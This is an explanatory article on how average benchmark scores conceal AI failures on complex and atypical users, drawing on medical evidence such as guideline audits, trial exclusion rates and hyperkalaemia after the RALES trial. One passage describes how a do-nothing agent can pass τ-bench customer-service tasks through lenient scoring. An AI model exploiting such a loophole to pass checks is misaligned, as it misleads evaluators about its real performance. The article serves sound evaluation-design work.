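# How average benchmark scores hide AI failures on complex and atypical users

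## How an average score can hide a group's failures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty software to repair, or requests like those a customer or patient would type. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet in use, so a benchmark tests it on a sample. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this sample as a proxy that should be representative enough to predict performance elsewhere.

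Most benchmarks report an aggregate score, a single number that averages results over all the tasks, cases or users in the test. Some scores are averages of averages. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations into one index, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. Such an index makes it easy to rank many systems, but it does not show which cases went wrong, and outsiders often cannot recover that detail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, uses whole-benchmark averages because question-level results are not public for many of them. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that leaves one accuracy figure for about 16,000 questions.

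An average score can stay high while a system fails most people in a particular group. People with complicated or unusual cases are most at risk.

### Complex users and atypical users

A complex user has several needs or conditions that interact, so the right answer for one depends on the others. For example, a 70-year-old woman with arthritis, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease might ask which painkiller to buy. Ibuprofen is reasonable for sore joints, but it can harm her kidneys and weaken the effect of some blood pressure drugs. Each of her conditions is common, but her question is hard to answer because she has all three.

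An atypical user is someone whose traits, circumstances or way of writing are rare in the test data, whether or not the case is complex. A healthy man of 25 who asks about a sore throat in Nigerian Pidgin has a simple question, but nobody in a standard English test writes as he does. A system that fails him may answer the same question correctly in standard English, whereas a system that fails the woman has missed an interaction. Some users are both complex and atypical, and a test that mixes the two difficulties cannot show which one caused a failure.

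### The arithmetic of the average

A subgroup is any part of the tested cases or users that the testers score separately. Suppose that a test divides into k subgroups that do not overlap. Write w₁ for the first subgroup's share of the cases and s₁ for the system's score on it, and so on up to wₖ and sₖ. The overall score S is the sum of each share times its score:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where the shares add up to 1.

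Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) write the mean in this form in *The Flaw of Averages* and give the example of a biology test that covers microbes, animals and plants. If most of the questions are about one of those fields and a model does well only there, its total score suggests a general competence in biology that the model lacks.

Two invented models show how large the effect can be. Model A scores 97% for 95% of users and 40% for the other 5%. Model B scores 93% for all users.

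| | Share of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Small group | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| Average score | | 94.15% | 93% |
| Failures among 10,000 users | | 585 | 700 |
| Failures in the small group (500 users) | | 300 | 35 |

Model A ranks first by about one point, but it fails three in five members of the small group, who make up one in twenty users and account for more than half of its failures. Model B fails 7% of the majority, compared with 3% for Model A. A buyer might reasonably prefer either model, but one who sees only the two averages would not know about this tradeoff.

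The ranking also depends on the small group's share of the test, which whoever assembled the test may have set without thinking about it. If that share is w, Model A's average is 97 − 57w, which drops below Model B's 93 once w passes about 7%, so a few more cases from the small group would put Model B ahead. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) documents the same dependence in a large dataset of human preferences between models' answers. None of the eight Claude models in that dataset reached the overall top 20, yet three of them were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Prompts that demand that kind of precision were rare in the dataset, so success on them hardly affected the overall ranking.

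If a system fails every case from a group that makes up a share w of all cases, and succeeds on the rest, its average score is 1 − w. A system can therefore score 95% while failing every case from a group that makes up 5% of the total, or 99% while failing every case from a group that makes up 1%.

The average can also be used to calculate the lowest score a group could have. If the average is S, a fraction 1 − S of all cases failed. In the worst case, all those failures belong to one group, and if that group makes up a fraction w of the cases, its failure rate is (1 − S) divided by w. At an average of 94%, a group with a fifth of the cases must score at least 70%, and a group with a tenth must score at least 40%. A group with 6% of the cases or less could fail every one.

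### When the mix of cases reverses a ranking

So far both models have faced the same users, but averages can mislead more severely when the models face different mixes of cases. Suppose system C gets 72 of 80 simple cases right (90%) and 6 of 20 complex ones (30%), while system D gets 19 of 20 simple cases right (95%) and 32 of 80 complex ones (40%). System D is better on both kinds of case, yet C gets 78 of 100 right overall and D gets 51.

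In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes the best-known medical case, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones: open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture.

| | Open surgery | Percutaneous |
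|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Larger or multiple stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the puncture for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall. This happened because surgeons used open surgery for about three quarters of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and the puncture for about three quarters of those with small stones. When both success rates are recalculated for the mix of all 700 patients (51% small stones, 49% large), open surgery is ahead, at about 83% against 78%.

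Splitting the data is not always the right correction. It is right here because stone size influenced the choice of treatment, so a fair comparison has to hold size constant. If the treatment had instead changed the size of the stones, splitting by size would have hidden part of the treatment's effect.

A full Simpson's paradox cannot occur on a benchmark where every system answers the same cases. Each subgroup then makes up the same share of every system's average, so a system that is better in every subgroup must have the higher average. The paradox can occur in records of real use, where people decide which system gets which job. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base, from five AI coding agents. In the pooled data, requests that credited a co-author had a lower acceptance rate than the others, by 21.5 percentage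 points among closed requests. Within most of the individual agents, they had a higher acceptance rate. The agents with the highest acceptance rates also seldom credited a co-author.

### Three ways a failure disappears

Dilution hides Model A's failures. The scorer has marked them as failures, but the group is too small to move the average. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from medical imaging, where a model can have high overall accuracy yet consistently fail to detect a rare but aggressive type of cancer. Anyone who has the case-level results and knows which cases belong to the group can undo dilution by scoring the group separately. According to the same survey, industry leaderboards rarely publish such breakdowns.

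Other failures are missing from the average because nobody tested the group. The group then has zero weight, so the average would be the same whether the system served it perfectly or failed it every time. For example, Artificial Analysis describes its main index as primarily an English-language suite. The firm also tests models in sixteen languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but reports those results separately from the index. A model could lose all its ability in Yoruba and keep its place in the main ranking. Where no separate test exists, reanalyzing the existing results cannot show how well the system serves the missing group, and somebody has to collect new cases.

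A failure can also count as a success when the scoring rule requires too little. τ-bench is a benchmark of AI agents that handle customers' requests under a company's rules. It checks whether the company's database ends in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains a required piece of text. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Designers can check for this flaw in advance by running a do-nothing agent on their own tasks. In *MultiVerse* (2026), another benchmark of AI agents, such an agent passed none of the 397 validation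 tasks.

Lenient scoring is especially likely to hide failures on complex users, because a full answer to their question has more parts. A rule that accepts one correct diagnosis will pass a consultation that misses the patient's other illnesses. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap directly.

Subgroup reporting and stratified evaluation are two partial remedies. Subgroup reporting, also called disaggregated evaluation, exposes dilution by publishing each subgroup's results beside the average. Some evaluators highlight the worst-group score, the lowest among the subgroups measured. In stratified evaluation, the designers fix the subgroups, called strata, before testing and draw enough cases from each to score it separately, so that no group they thought of is absent. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*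 (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI-simulated survey respondents by requiring predictions to hold within each stratum as well as on average. Neither remedy corrects a lenient scoring rule, which would inflate every subgroup's score.

### Medicine as a comparison

Medical researchers have studied the gap between average results and individual patients for decades, and several of their terms are useful here. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. With enough patients, this gives both groups a similar mix of mild and severe cases, a protection the kidney stone comparison lacked. Exclusion criteria are rules that keep certain patients out of a trial, such as those above a set age or with poor kidney function. External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people and settings. Randomising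 does not ensure external validity, because it balances only the patients the trial admits.

Doctors use clinical guidelines to apply trial results in practice. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025) describes a guideline as a document of evidence-based recommendations, primarily about one disease such as diabetes or hypertension. Many patients don't fit that format because they have multimorbidity, which means two or more long-term conditions. The same review puts its prevalence at one person in three, and at 43% of the population in North America. Comorbidity is a related term for a further condition in a patient whom doctors are studying or treating for a main one. Patients with multimorbidity are often complex users, so complex users are not necessarily rare. Trials and guidelines can still underrepresent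 or omit a group that is common in the clinic, and audits of guidelines and trial exclusions have measured how often this happens.

Researchers can report a trial's result as a relative effect, the proportional change in a risk, or as an absolute effect, the change in percentage points. A drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers a 4% risk by one point and a 40% risk by ten. The group with the larger relative effect can also have the smaller absolute effect. Bonovas and Piovani reproduce data from eight Dutch hospitals that compare urinary infection rates in patients who did and did not receive preventive antibiotics. The rate was 2.59 times as high in patients on antibiotics where infections were rare, a gap of 1.1 points, and 2.03 times as high where they were common, a gap of almost 7 points. (The antibiotics were not randomly assigned, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not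 evidence that the drugs caused infections.) A treatment effect that differs in size or direction between kinds of patient is called effect modification, and whether it appears can depend on which scale researchers use.

Clinical trials are structured much like AI tests and can hide harm in similar ways. A trial's headline result is an average over its participants, which can dilute harm to a few of them. Exclusion criteria keep some patients out of the trial. A trial that counted only heart attacks would record a success for a patient who avoided one but suffered serious bleeding from the drug. After a treatment enters general use, however, researchers can follow patients unlike the trial's participants and see what happened to them, which is evidence a benchmark cannot supply.

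The comparison with trials is limited because a trial measures how patients fare with a treatment compared with similar patients without it, while a benchmark score usually measures only how often the answer is right. A score of 40% for some group does not show whether its members would do better or worse with no AI system.

The other difference is that a drug is fixed. A doctor can change the dose or choose another drug, but the tablet has the same contents whatever the patient says. An AI system can respond to what it is told about the person, so the woman with kidney disease may get a better answer if she mentions her kidneys. Her group's score therefore depends partly on how much the test's designers say about her in the question. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) added up to five personal facts to requests for health and financial advice, and had an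 AI judge rate the safety of the answers from three leading models of that year. The extra facts did not fully close the gap between how safe the advice looked for a generic person and how safe it was for highly vulnerable users.

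## Audits of disease guidelines and of who trials leave out

Researchers can find gaps in medical evidence without following any patients, either by reading the guidelines doctors use or by counting how many ordinary patients a trial's exclusion criteria would keep out. These audits identify the patients whom the advice and evidence overlook, but they do not show whether anyone was harmed as a result.

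### One patient under five guidelines

In 1999, 48% of people aged 65 or over in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, had at least three chronic conditions. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, examined how well guidelines served such patients. The researchers chose prominent guidelines for nine diseases that are common at that age and that primary care doctors usually manage. Two investigators read each guideline separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

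Seven of the nine guidelines gave advice for patients with one other specific disease. Only four addressed older people with several diseases, sometimes very narrowly. The osteoarthritis guideline, for example, did so only for patients at high risk of bleeding from certain painkillers. Only the diabetes guideline compared how long a treatment takes to help with how long the patient is likely to live. None of the nine discussed the burden that following all the treatment at once places on patients or their carers.

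To gauge that burden, Boyd and colleagues drew up a treatment plan for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), all of moderate severity. They kept the plan as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed, choosing generic drugs with few daily doses and, where they could, one drug for two conditions.

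The plan still came to 12 drugs. She would take 19 doses a day, at five times, and another tablet once a week. Without insurance the drugs would cost her $406.45 a month, or $4,877 a year. She would also have 14 non-drug tasks, even after the researchers merged all the dietary advice into one task. These included checking her feet, doing aerobic exercise on most days and avoiding anything in her surroundings that might worsen her lungs. Her doctors would have their own list of vaccinations, blood tests, foot examinations and referrals.

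Some of these instructions conflict. The naproxen for her joints can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. Combined with the aspirin in her diabetes treatment, it also makes bleeding more likely. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline advises caution with it if diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet. Each recommendation may be sound for a patient with only the one disease, but the combined advice is not sound for a complex user of the guidelines like her, who has five diseases.

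The researchers had to use their own judgment where a guideline was vague, so other doctors would have written a somewhat different plan, though the researchers expected it to be about as complicated.

### Paying doctors for adherence

Boyd and colleagues wrote when American insurers, including Medicare, were moving towards "pay for performance", which ties part of a doctor's income to meeting quality standards, many of which come from guidelines for single diseases. The insurer calculates the share of eligible patients whose care met the standard. This gives the doctor an aggregate score, which has the same weakness as an aggregate score for an AI system.

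In a hypothetical example, a doctor has 100 patients with diabetes and is scored on the share who receive tight control of blood sugar, as the standard requires. For 20 of them, who are frail and have other illnesses, tight control would do more harm than good. If the doctor treats every patient correctly, the score is 80%. A colleague with the same patients could score 100% by applying the standard to everyone or by persuading the 20 frail patients to find another practice.

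Boyd and colleagues warned of both responses. Patients who count towards a standard that they cannot or should not meet could become "medical hot potatoes", whom doctors have a financial reason to avoid. The diabetes guideline suggested looser control for some older people. But guidelines assume that doctors will use their judgment and consider what patients want, and a payment formula can't easily measure either.

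If an insurer left the sickest patients out of the calculation, doctors would no longer be penalised for treating them, but they would also not be rewarded for treating them better. Many quality measures already had an upper age limit, such as 75, with the same effect. Boyd and colleagues preferred to measure things that matter more to these patients, such as coordination between doctors and decisions made jointly with the patient. Their warning was a prediction based on the incentives, without data on how doctors paid in this way behaved.

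### Interactions across twelve guidelines

A plan for one invented patient does not show how often guidelines conflict. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) objected in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* that earlier studies usually relied on single hypothetical patients with carefully selected conditions, which probably overstates the problem. They named Boyd's study as one example. Another example, which *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions* summarises, followed five British guidelines for two hypothetical patients.

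Dumbreck and colleagues instead took 12 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose guidelines set the national standard for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and examined every long-term drug treatment they recommended starting. The researchers focused on type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, and added nine other common conditions that often accompany them. A family doctor and two pharmacists listed the drugs and looked each one up in the *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference on prescribing.

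The panel searched for two kinds of conflict. In a drug-disease interaction, a drug for one condition is unsuitable for most people who also have another. In a drug-drug interaction, two drugs cause problems when taken together. The panel counted a drug-drug interaction as potentially serious if the formulary listed the combination as one to avoid or to use only with caution and monitoring.

| Guideline | Drugs it recommends | Potentially serious drug-drug interactions | Drug-disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease |
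|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 133 | 32 | 27 |
| Depression | 13 | 89 | 6 | 6 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 111 | 10 | 10 |

The guidelines mentioned very few of these interactions. The diabetes guideline covered two of its 133 drug-drug interactions, and the heart failure guideline covered none of its 111. The depression guideline warned only that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressants, can cause bleeding when combined with aspirin or similar painkillers. The three guidelines discussed two of the 48 drug-disease interactions.

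Drug-disease interactions were uncommon apart from those with chronic kidney disease. This is partly because the panel counted advice to change the dose for kidney disease but not for other conditions. Even without the dose changes, however, 13 of the remaining 18 interactions in the diabetes guideline involve the kidneys. Kidney disease affects about 14% of people with type 2 diabetes and 23% of those with heart failure, but only 4% of those with depression. Dumbreck and colleagues therefore suggested that guideline developers should always decide explicitly whether kidney disease is common enough among their patients to need a warning.

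The totals for drug-drug interactions are harder to interpret. "Potentially serious" refers to how bad the harm would be if it occurred, not how likely it is, and no patient takes all 23 drugs in the diabetes guideline. Only about a fifth of the interactions for each condition involved a first-line drug, one recommended for nearly everybody with that condition.

The number of people a conflict could affect also depends on how often the two conditions occur together. Statins, a first-line treatment in diabetes, can damage muscle when combined with ciclosporin, a second-line drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Only 1.4% of people with diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis, and few of those would need ciclosporin. By contrast, more than 27% of people with depression have a painful condition, and British doctors often prescribe the painkiller tramadol, which interacts with SSRI antidepressants and can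 cause serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction. The risk seems low, but nobody has measured it well.

For some patients the conflicts leave few options. Dumbreck and colleagues describe a man of 72 with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and chronic kidney disease who has just developed type 2 diabetes. His heart failure rules out pioglitazone. Drugs called sulphonylureas interact with the warfarin he takes to prevent clots. He could take metformin if his doctor watches his kidneys closely. He too is an invented patient, but each of his other three conditions affects about one in ten people in their seventies with type 2 diabetes.

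The audit shows that doctors who relied on these guidelines alone would have found almost no warnings about the conflicts between them. Its counts don't measure injuries, because a doctor may know about an interaction that the guideline omits, and choose another drug or order extra blood tests. To measure harm, researchers need the records of patients who took the drugs, as they had after doctors began to prescribe spironolactone widely for heart failure.

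### A separate guideline for multimorbidity

NICE responded mainly with a new guideline, *Multimorbidity* (2016), which is organised around the patient's whole situation, whatever their diseases. In it, NICE warns doctors that the evidence behind single-condition guidance regularly comes from people without multimorbidity who take fewer medicines. It asks doctors to find out how much of a burden the treatment has become, discuss what the patient most wants from it, and agree an individual plan that may involve stopping some drugs.

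NICE also tells doctors to use this approach for any adult who takes 15 or more regular medicines, and to consider it for those who take 10 to 14, or fewer if they are at particular risk. Boyd's hypothetical patient takes 12, so a doctor following the guideline would consider it for her. The doctor might start with her weekly alendronate tablet, one of a class of bone-strengthening drugs called bisphosphonates. NICE tells doctors to discuss stopping these after three years, because there is no consistent evidence that three more years of treatment bring further benefit. NICE adds that the case for other preventive drugs weakens when frailty or another illness shortens life expectancy.

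The guidelines for individual diseases have changed less. *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 of them, all published by NICE between 2013 and 2024. All but one offered some advice on a specific accompanying condition. Only 11 mentioned multiple long-term conditions as such, and four of those referred readers to the 2016 guideline. None had a section on how to adapt care for these patients.

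Pretorius and colleagues also listed all 4,256 possible pairings of a guideline with another condition and found that the guidelines covered 9% of them. Coverage was 30% when both conditions affected the same organ system and 7% when they did not, so a cardiology guideline is more likely to cover a second heart problem than depression or arthritis. Many of the pairings are rare or need no special advice, and the researchers did not expect every guideline to cover them all, so the remaining 91% should not all be counted as failures.

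In Canada, which has no central body for writing guidelines, Tseng and colleagues examined 2,509 individual recommendations from 18 guidelines on 14 diseases. Of these, 72% named only the guideline's own disease, and 66% did not state any health outcome, good or bad. Fewer than 1% gave the number needed to treat (how many patients must take a treatment for one to benefit) or a measure of cost-effectiveness. A patient who cannot manage 12 drugs needs this information to decide which ones to keep.

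The Canadian figures have limits. A recommendation that names one disease may still be right for someone with three, and some of the guidelines printed the supporting evidence beside the recommendation. All 18 date from 2018 or earlier, so newer editions may do better. But Australian dementia guidelines have a similar gap. According to *A need to integrate pharmacological management for multimorbidity into dementia guidelines*, none of the seven in use gives specific direction on managing medicines for patients with multimorbidity.

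More thorough guidelines would not close the gap entirely. In *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, Scherer and Burgers (2024) report on ten years of work by an international group on guidelines and multimorbidity, and point out that a guideline covering every combination of conditions could run to thousands of pages. Doctors already lack the time to apply existing guidelines. In one simulation they cite, following all the applicable American guidelines for 2,500 adults took up to 27 hours per working day. Scherer and Burgers would rather limit guidelines to the most important problems, or to general principles of good care. Dumbreck and colleagues hoped that electronic records could one day combine the advice for all of a patient's conditions, though they said the design needed more research.

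### How many patients trials exclude

Guidelines contain little about multimorbidity partly because the trials behind them provide little evidence on it. Researchers can measure this gap by applying a trial's exclusion criteria to the records of ordinary patients with the same disease and counting how many the trial would have excluded. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) reviewed 50 studies that had done this, covering 305 trials in 31 conditions.

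The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients, and only 16 of the 305 trials would have excluded fewer than a quarter. The median was higher for some common diseases, at 83.0% for high blood pressure, 84.3% for COPD and 96.0% for asthma. It was lower for HIV (42.0%) and for atrial fibrillation (34.9%), the irregular heartbeat in the example above. In the studies that listed the criteria they had applied, the most common concerned disease severity, followed by comorbidity and age.

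Estimates at low risk of bias were lower, averaging about 60%. He and colleagues judged the risk of bias by how a study selected its trials, whether its patients were suitable for the treatment, and whether it applied all the important criteria. Most of the poor ratings came from unsuitable patients, who inflate the exclusion rate. Suppose a trial tests an emergency treatment for sudden heart failure, and a study applies its criteria to stable patients on a family doctor's list. Nearly all of them would fail, but none of them needed the treatment, so leaving them out doesn't weaken the evidence.

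The weaker estimates were 17.2 percentage points higher on average, but only 9.2 points higher once He and colleagues adjusted for the disease, funding source, type of clinic and date. The other 8 points reflect differences in which trials the weaker studies examined. The studies also undercount exclusions, because most of the 50 applied only the criteria they could check in coded records, and none could reproduce a recruiter's private judgment that a patient seemed too frail to take part. For a general statement about trials, 60% is a safer figure than 77%, and it still means that most patients would not have qualified.

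Even careful estimates of how many patients a single trial would exclude can disagree. ARISTOTLE, a 2011 trial in atrial fibrillation, would have excluded 38.7% of patients in one set of primary care records and 71.1% in another, and He and colleagues rated both comparisons as low risk. An exclusion rate therefore depends on both the trial and the group of patients, much as an aggregate score depends on both the AI system and the mix of cases.

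He and colleagues found no statistically significant change over time in the share of patients that trials excluded. After adjustment, trials published from 2012 to 2018 excluded 6.5 percentage points fewer patients than those from the 1990s. The margin of error ran from 13.8 points fewer to 0.7 points more, so the data are compatible with a modest improvement or none.

He and colleagues note that excluding patients from a trial matters only if the treatment's effect differs between the patients admitted and those left out (effect modification). The exclusion rate does not show whether it does, so a high rate alone does not mean the trial's result is wrong for excluded patients. It shows what share of patients must assume that the result applies to them, as they would with a benchmark that contained no cases like theirs.

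Guideline authors could check how the patients they make assumptions about differ from those eligible for trials. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* (Mumtaz, McMinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes this comparison using the records of 1.17 million British patients. The user enters a trial's criteria, and the program compares eligible with ineligible patients on age, comorbidities, prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths. The group writing NICE's guideline on gout received an analysis of this kind and published it as an appendix. The program is a prototype and has been evaluated only through comments from guideline developers, who liked it. Its effect on the quality of recommendations remains to be tested.

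### Who takes part in trials

Applying a trial's eligibility criteria to the records of patients outside it shows who could have taken part, but not who did, because doctors choose whom to invite and patients choose whether to accept. Hanlon, Hannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of people with comorbidity and multimorbidity in clinical trials*, obtained data on actual participants. They compared 122,969 people from 116 industry-funded drug trials in 22 conditions with patients who had the same conditions in a sample of 2.3 million people in Wales. They adjusted the Welsh figures to match the participants' age and sex.

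Trial participants had about half as many comorbidities as patients in the community, but the gap varied widely by disease. In type 2 diabetes, participants averaged 0.79 comorbidities, compared with 2.95 for patients in the community. In osteoarthritis, which had only one trial, the averages were 1.79 and 2.14.

Even so, multimorbidity was common in the trials. The table gives the share of people with at least two comorbidities, and therefore at least three conditions.

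| Condition | Trial participants | Community patients |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 9% | 54% |
| Asthma | 12% | 51% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 27% | 78% |
| COPD | 43% | 75% |
| Osteoporosis | 60% | 79% |

These figures can be consistent with trials excluding most patients, because the two studies measured different things. A patient can fail to qualify because of age or mild disease and have no comorbidity, while a trial that bars people with heart disease may accept someone with arthritis, depression and chronic pain. Hanlon and colleagues found no link between the number of conditions a trial excluded on paper and the number of comorbidities among its participants. Trials of the same disease also differed widely in comorbidity, and some came close to the community average. It seems that sponsors can recruit more patients with comorbidities in ordinary commercial trials, but relaxing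 the written criteria may not be enough.

The finding also means that data from completed trials already contain some of the missing evidence. Hanlon and colleagues urged researchers to use those data to test whether treatments work differently in people with several conditions. Researchers would have to choose how to group these patients, since even six conditions can occur in 64 combinations. Hanlon's team suggested that trials report results for each common comorbidity and by the number of comorbidities a patient has.

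The researchers' own data almost entirely miss chronic kidney disease, which accounted for 43 of the 48 drug-disease interactions that Dumbreck and colleagues found. Trial sponsors had often removed participants' medical histories to protect their privacy, so the researchers inferred comorbidities from the medicines people were taking. This works well for diabetes, which has its own drugs, but not for chronic kidney disease, which has no specific medicine.

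## Harm observed in patients unlike those in the trials

Doctors began to prescribe the drug spironolactone widely for heart failure after a trial in 1999. Many of the people who then took it were older than the trial's participants or had weaker kidneys. Researchers in several countries have used medical records to study what happened to these patients.

### The RALES trial and its exclusions

Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*, reported the results of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES). They enrolled 1,663 patients with severe heart failure who were already taking an ACE inhibitor, a standard drug for heart failure and high blood pressure. They randomly assigned 822 to 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 to a placebo. Over an average of two years, 46% of the placebo group and 35% of the spironolactone group died.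 Spironolactone reduced the relative risk of death by 30% and prevented about one death for every nine patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early because the drug was clearly working.

Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and excrete potassium. ACE inhibitors partly suppress aldosterone too, so a patient who takes both drugs excretes less potassium. Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm and cause sudden death. According to NEJM Clinician, the danger is greater at higher doses and in patients whose kidneys work poorly.

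Serious hyperkalaemia was rare in RALES, occurring in 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo (Villacorta and Villacorta, 2017, *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*). But the investigators had excluded anyone with potassium above 5.0 mmol/l or with more than 2.5 mg/dl (221 µmol/l) of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. They also excluded people with active cancer, liver failure or any other life-threatening disease. They tested participants' blood about once a month for three months, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that.

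Some doctors objected almost immediately. *Some question study results on spironolactone treatment for CHF* (2000), a news report, describes a letter from two Belgian geriatricians whose heart failure patients averaged 83 years old, compared with 65 in the trial. They warned that kidney function in such patients is often poor even when creatinine looks normal. Other doctors worried about patients with diabetes. Bertram Pitt, who led the trial, replied that nearly a quarter of the participants had diabetes and that nobody on spironolactone had died of hyperkalaemia. Of the 24 participants who developed it, nine had diabetes and four were 80 or older. He found no significant difference in risk for patients with diabetes, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out. Pitt, too, told doctors to monitor potassium and not to give the drug to people above the trial's creatinine limit.

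### Ontario after the trial

In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. They focused on patients recently hospitalized for heart failure who were taking ACE inhibitors.

| Per 1,000 of these patients | 1994 | 2001 |
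|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths linked to hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The researchers compared the 2001 figures with the numbers they would have expected without the change. They estimated 560 additional admissions that year (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 additional deaths in hospital (27 to 120).

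These patients differed from the participants in RALES. Denis Pouchain's CNGE teaching note for French family doctors, *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, reports that their average age was 78, that 40% had diabetes, and that 15% were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, which also raise potassium. Most had heart failure in which the heart pumps with normal force but fills poorly, whereas RALES had admitted only patients whose hearts pumped weakly. Pouchain concludes that many of them could not have entered the trial.

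Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, but this does not show that the drug failed to help. About 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking it. If it had prevented one death for every nine of them, as in RALES, there would have been about 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 over two years. Several hundred in every 1,000 would have died in that time if the death rate was similar to that in RALES, so a fall of 13 would be easy to miss.

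### What a before-and-after study can show about cause

Juurlink and colleagues compared the same kind of patient before and after an event, without assigning anyone to take spironolactone. The effect of any other change over the same years could therefore be mistaken for the effect of the event.

The timing makes a coincidence less likely. According to Pouchain, prescriptions, admissions and deaths were stable from 1994 to 1999, and all three rose significantly within about three months of publication. Slow changes, such as an ageing population, would not produce a sudden jump. The harm is also of a type the drugs would be expected to cause, because blocking aldosterone raises potassium. Randomised trials confirm that drugs of this class cause hyperkalaemia. The review *Hyperkalemia* cites a pooled analysis of more than 16,000 patients in which it affected 9.3% of those on the drugs and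 4.3% of those on placebo.

The new prescriptions therefore almost certainly caused some of the extra admissions. The figure of 560 is less certain. Doctors who had read about the risk may have tested potassium levels more often and recorded cases they would once have missed. Other prescribing habits may have changed in the same months. But hospital records omit people who died suddenly at home, so the true number could be higher.

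The Ontario rates also cannot show why the harm occurred. The patients were older than those in RALES, many had other diseases, and their doctors may have tested their blood less often or prescribed larger doses. Any of these could raise the rate of hyperkalaemia. If the main cause was the type of patient, doctors should prescribe the drug to fewer people, but if it was poor monitoring, they could keep prescribing it and test patients' blood more often.

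### Tayside and the case for monitoring

In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010), Wei, Struthers and colleagues repeated the comparison in Tayside, a Scottish region with about 400,000 patients. They expected a better result because they believed doctors there managed the risk better than doctors in Canada did.

Spironolactone use rose steeply in Tayside too. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, it rose from 19.8 per 100 patients in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001. Yet the rate of potassium readings above 6 mmol/l fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100, and to 2.9 by 2007. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia across the whole region stayed at two or three in each period the researchers reported.

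Wei and colleagues credited careful monitoring. The number of potassium tests in patients on the drug doubled between early 1999 and late 2001. Mild hyperkalaemia became more common but severe hyperkalaemia did not, as one would expect if doctors were catching the problem early. Of the 578 patients whose potassium passed 6 mmol/l between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug and another 6% took a lower dose.

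But the number of patients on the drug also doubled over those years, so the number of tests per patient stayed at about five every six months, before and after RALES. That is far more than the trial's own schedule required, though the count includes tests on patients in hospital. If monitoring protected people in Tayside, it was probably because doctors there already tested often and kept doing so as prescriptions grew. The study cannot establish that monitoring protected patients, because it had no group of similar patients with less testing and the researchers did not adjust for other differences.

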